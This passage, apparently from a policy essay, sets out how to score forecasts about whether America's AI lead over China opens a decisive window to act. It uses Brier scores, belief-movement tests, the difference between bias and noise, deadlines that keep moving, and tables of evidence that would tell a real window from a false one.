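| The lead exists | China's best released model is at least six months behind on a named index | January 2027 |
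| It will last long enough | The lag is still at least six months two years later | January 2029 |
| It can bring a lasting result | A named military or economic advantage survives for two years after China matches the models behind it | Probably the 2030s |
| The move will work | Tighter controls make the lag at least three months longer than it would otherwise be | Only indirectly |
| Waiting would be worse | The same controls would achieve less if they began in 2028 | Only indirectly |

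The last two rows compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise, and nobody can observe both. An adviser can still give two forecasts, one for the lag with tighter controls and one for the lag without them. We can score only the forecast for the option the government chooses. If an adviser's scored forecasts are accurate over many decisions, that is some reason to trust the unscored ones.

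Second, an independent person should record the probabilities, along with the exact index and date, before the results are known, so that people can't misremember what they expected. The record should include advisers who thought the window was closed and those whose proposals the government rejected. Otherwise it will overrepresent optimists, and their optimism will look like a general bias.

Third, the forecasts need a score. The usual choice is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist who proposed it in 1950:

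*B* = Σ(*f* − *o*)² / *N*

Here *f* is the probability given to an event, *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and *N* is the number of forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Suppose an adviser gives 90% and 70% to the first two beliefs in the table, which both prove true, and 80% to another claim, which proves false. The score is (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.64) / 3, or about 0.25, mostly because of the one confident mistake. Answering 50% every time would do about as well.

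Advisers get the best expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe. If an adviser thinks an event is 70% likely, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while saying 100% gives a worse score of 0.30. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that a forecaster who claims unjustified certainty is "fooling nobody but himself". The incentive to be honest only works on people who care about their score, and a lobbyist might accept a bad score in exchange for a new law.

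A forecast score means little without a baseline to compare it with. Brier gives ten rain forecasts that score 0.19 on his original scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). It rained on three of the ten occasions, and someone who knew only that and forecast a 30% chance each time would have scored 0.42. For AI leads, the simplest baseline is to forecast that the gap will stay the same. That forecast would have been hard to beat in recent years, when the measured lag was usually around seven months.

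Fourth, we should count both false alarms and missed windows, because a good average score can hide a disastrous miss. Suppose a real window opens in one year out of 50. An adviser who puts the chance at zero every year scores 0.02. A second adviser says 20% in ordinary years and 90% in the right one, and scores 0.04. The first adviser has the better (lower) score but missed the only window. A government that acted whenever the second adviser's probability exceeded 50% would have acted only in the right year.

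The last step is to check whether people change their minds when they should. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, offer a test that doesn't require knowing how anyone should have interpreted the news. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability a person gives, and movement as the sum of squared changes in *p*. For a rational person, movement should on average equal the reduction in uncertainty.

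Someone who starts at 50% has an uncertainty of 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5), so their movement, the sum of the squared changes in their forecast, should average 0.25 by the time the answer is known. If they go from 50% to 80%, then to 30%, back to 80%, and then learn that the event did not happen, their movement is 1.23. One such history could be bad luck, but the same pattern over many questions would show that they overreact to news. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found about 20% more movement than there should have been. Observers who thought that America's AI lead had shrunk from years to weeks may have overreacted in the same way.

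Stubbornness is harder to detect, because a person who stays near 70% for years may have ignored the evidence or may have seen none that justified a change. A single record of small revisions cannot prove which. It helps to ask in advance what would change the person's mind. If an adviser says the estimate would fall from 70% to 40% if China produced a match within six months, and it stays at 70% after that happens, the adviser should explain why.

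### Bias, noise and deliberate exaggeration

Leaders may not be biased towards seeing windows even if most of the windows they see are false. Suppose that in 100 rivalries, leaders see a window in 20, but only eight of those windows are real, and they miss 12 real windows in the other 80. Sixty per cent of the windows they see are false, but 20 real windows exist, so leaders are often wrong about which rivalries have windows without overestimating how many do. Van Evera's ten failures and three successes cannot rule this out, because he did not count missed windows in the same way.

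Bias is error in a predictable direction, and noise is random error. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, consider it difficult and perhaps impossible to separate the two in forecasts of a single event. They can be separated across many events, which is why Friedman could detect a bias towards false positives in tens of thousands of officials' judgements. Satopää and colleagues studied forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies, in which training, teamwork and selecting talented forecasters all improved accuracy. All three worked mainly by reducing noise, even the training meant to correct biases.

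Random error and shared bias require different remedies. If five independent analysts estimate a rival's lag without bias, and each has a typical error of four months, their average has a typical error of about 1.8 months. If all five also underestimate the lag by three months, averaging does not remove that bias.

Some errors are deliberate. In *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009) explain why builders often promise too much. Honest mistakes are most common when people get little feedback on earlier forecasts, while deception is most common when they profit from a wrong forecast. In their data, forecasts for rail projects were about double the real number of passengers, but forecasts for road projects were not biased this way. Rail projects usually compete for limited grants, while roads tend to get their money in blocks. In a study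 of 234 projects, deliberately slanted forecasts were named as a main cause of error in 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects.

People who announce AI windows get little feedback and often have much to gain, so we should expect both honest and deliberate errors. Flyvbjerg and colleagues mention computer game makers who try to keep customers from buying a competitor's game by repeatedly announcing release dates that they miss. An AI company that tells investors its competitors will soon be unable to catch up has a similar motive. But *Optimism bias in project appraisal* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) shows that project selection alone could make construction forecasts look too optimistic, even if the original forecasts were unbiased.

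| Source of error | Pattern over many claims | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Private and public estimates are wrong in the same direction | Adjust for the average past error |
| Noise | Errors go both ways and differ between equally informed people | Average independent estimates |
| Exaggeration | Public estimates are higher than private ones | Rely on private estimates and costly decisions |
| Selection | Estimates behind chosen actions are too high, but the full set is not | Score rejected proposals as well |

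When a company keeps its estimates secret, its spending can help show what it believes. If it tells legislators that everything will be decided within two years but signs ten-year contracts that make sense only in a long competition, it probably doesn't fully believe its own deadline. This evidence is imperfect, since a careful company might sign such contracts in case its deadline is wrong.

### Deadlines that keep moving

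Suppose someone has announced three times that there is a 70% chance of a decisive shift within two years. The three periods do not overlap, and no shift has occurred. If the 70% figure was right each time, the chance of three misses is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If the true chance was 20% each time, the chance of three misses is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. The misses therefore favour the lower figure by 19 to 1.

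How much this should change our minds depends on what we believed before. Someone who thought the two figures equally plausible should now be 95% confident in the lower one, while someone who had favored the speaker's figure by nine to one should be about 68% confident in the lower one. The calculation doesn't show that 20% is correct, since a true chance of 10% would make three misses even more likely, at 73%.

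The evidence is much weaker if the claims overlap. If the speaker makes three two-year claims a year apart, they cover four years instead of six. If the chance of a shift is the same every year, the probability of four years without one is 9% on the speaker's figure and 64% on the lower one, so the ratio falls from 19 to about 7. If three people make the same claim about the same two years, their three failed predictions count as only one test, and the ratio is less than 3 to 1.

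Past misses are even weaker evidence against the latest claim if the chance of a shift rises over time. Suppose the true chance was 10% in the first period, 30% in the second and 70% in the third. The probability of three misses is then 19%, compared with 51% if the chance was 20% in every period, so the misses favor the constant chance by less than 3 to 1. In the rising case, the speaker greatly overestimated the first two windows but was right about the third, and might well be right about the fourth. Since AI has improved so quickly, old misses are better evidence that the speaker began making these claims too early than that the latest one is wrong.

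The chance that the shift will come soon can rise simply because time has passed without it. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the shift will come within eight years and thinks each year equally likely.

| Years without a shift | Chance in the next two years | Chance by the original end date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 33% | 67% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% |

The same arithmetic applies to a lost document that is probably in one of a desk's eight drawers. After *n* drawers turn out to be empty, the chance that it is in one of the others is (8 − *n*) / (10 − *n*), as Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* shows. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, point out that this is counterintuitive, because each failure makes success on the next try more likely but success overall less likely.

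We should therefore ask forecasters for both the chance of the shift within the next two years and the chance by the original end date. A forecaster who raises the two-year figure from 20% to 33% after four quiet years may be reasoning well. But if they also keep the chance by the original end date at 80%, they need new evidence that the shift is coming.

An expected date is less informative than either number. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values could come from a rational person with suitable evidence, so moving a forecast from 2026 to 2027 and then to 2028 does not by itself show bias. Some delay in the expected date is normal even without new evidence. The forecaster in the table at first expects the shift in about four years, if it comes by the end date. After two years without the shift, the middle of the remaining period is one year later than the original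 guess.

### Observations that would count for each side

Evidence can distinguish a real window from a false one only if it is more likely in one case than in the other. A new benchmark record is weak evidence, because the leader would probably keep setting records either way. A rival's alarm is also weak evidence, because rivals may share the leader's mistake.

| Observation | Suggests a real window | Suggests a false window | When available |
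|---|---|---|---|
| Time rivals take to match a new ability | Longer than the planned move needs | Shorter than the move needs | Now, for released models |
| Independent red-team assessments | Testers find no practical way for the rival to recover | Testers find cheap countermeasures | Now, though often secret |
| Results of similar moves made earlier and later | Early moves achieved more | Delay made little difference | Partly now |
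| Private estimates | As high as public claims, and made before the decision | Lower than public claims, or high only afterwards | Mostly years later |
| Military or economic effects of a lead | They last after rivals catch up | They fade when rivals catch up | Mostly years later |

Analysts can already measure how quickly rivals match a new ability, but whether the lead is long enough depends on the action planned. Eight months without a Chinese equivalent of Claude Mythos Preview is ample for a cyber operation that takes weeks to prepare, but far too short for a plan that requires thousands of new interceptors.

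A government considering a sprint could ask a red team, a group whose job is to defeat a plan, to play the rival and look for ways to survive. These might include stealing the leader's models, using decoys to protect the rival's missiles or switching to cheaper technology. The government should give the team the same intelligence a real rival might have and protect its members from pressure to approve the plan. It could also check whether the team can tell good plans from bad ones by including some old plans whose results are known but unfamiliar to the team.

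Export controls offer some evidence about the effects of delay, because governments have tightened and loosened them at different times. Analysts could compare Chinese companies that lost access to chips early with those that lost it later. The comparison would be rough, since governments may target the strongest companies first and companies can stockpile chips if they expect new rules.

Lasting effects take longer to observe. A country could gain a great deal from being first and then lose the advantage once its rival has similar models, as happens when both sides adopt the same weapon. To call a lead decisive, analysts would need to see an advantage that remains after the rival catches up, such as control of a market that the rival cannot re-enter. Even that advantage might come from better factories or more allies, so analysts would also need to compare countries with similar models but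 different resources.

Some facts may never become available. Nobody will see how a rival would have behaved if the leader had waited, and even the rival's decision-makers may not know whether they would have attacked. For these questions, we can judge only whether people's beliefs were reasonable when they acted on them.

To keep their private estimates from staying hidden for decades, AI companies and government agencies could deposit dated copies with an independent auditor now, sealed until a fixed date or until a major decision has passed. In 2029 the auditor could compare what each had told investors, voters and rivals in 2027 with what its own experts had believed.
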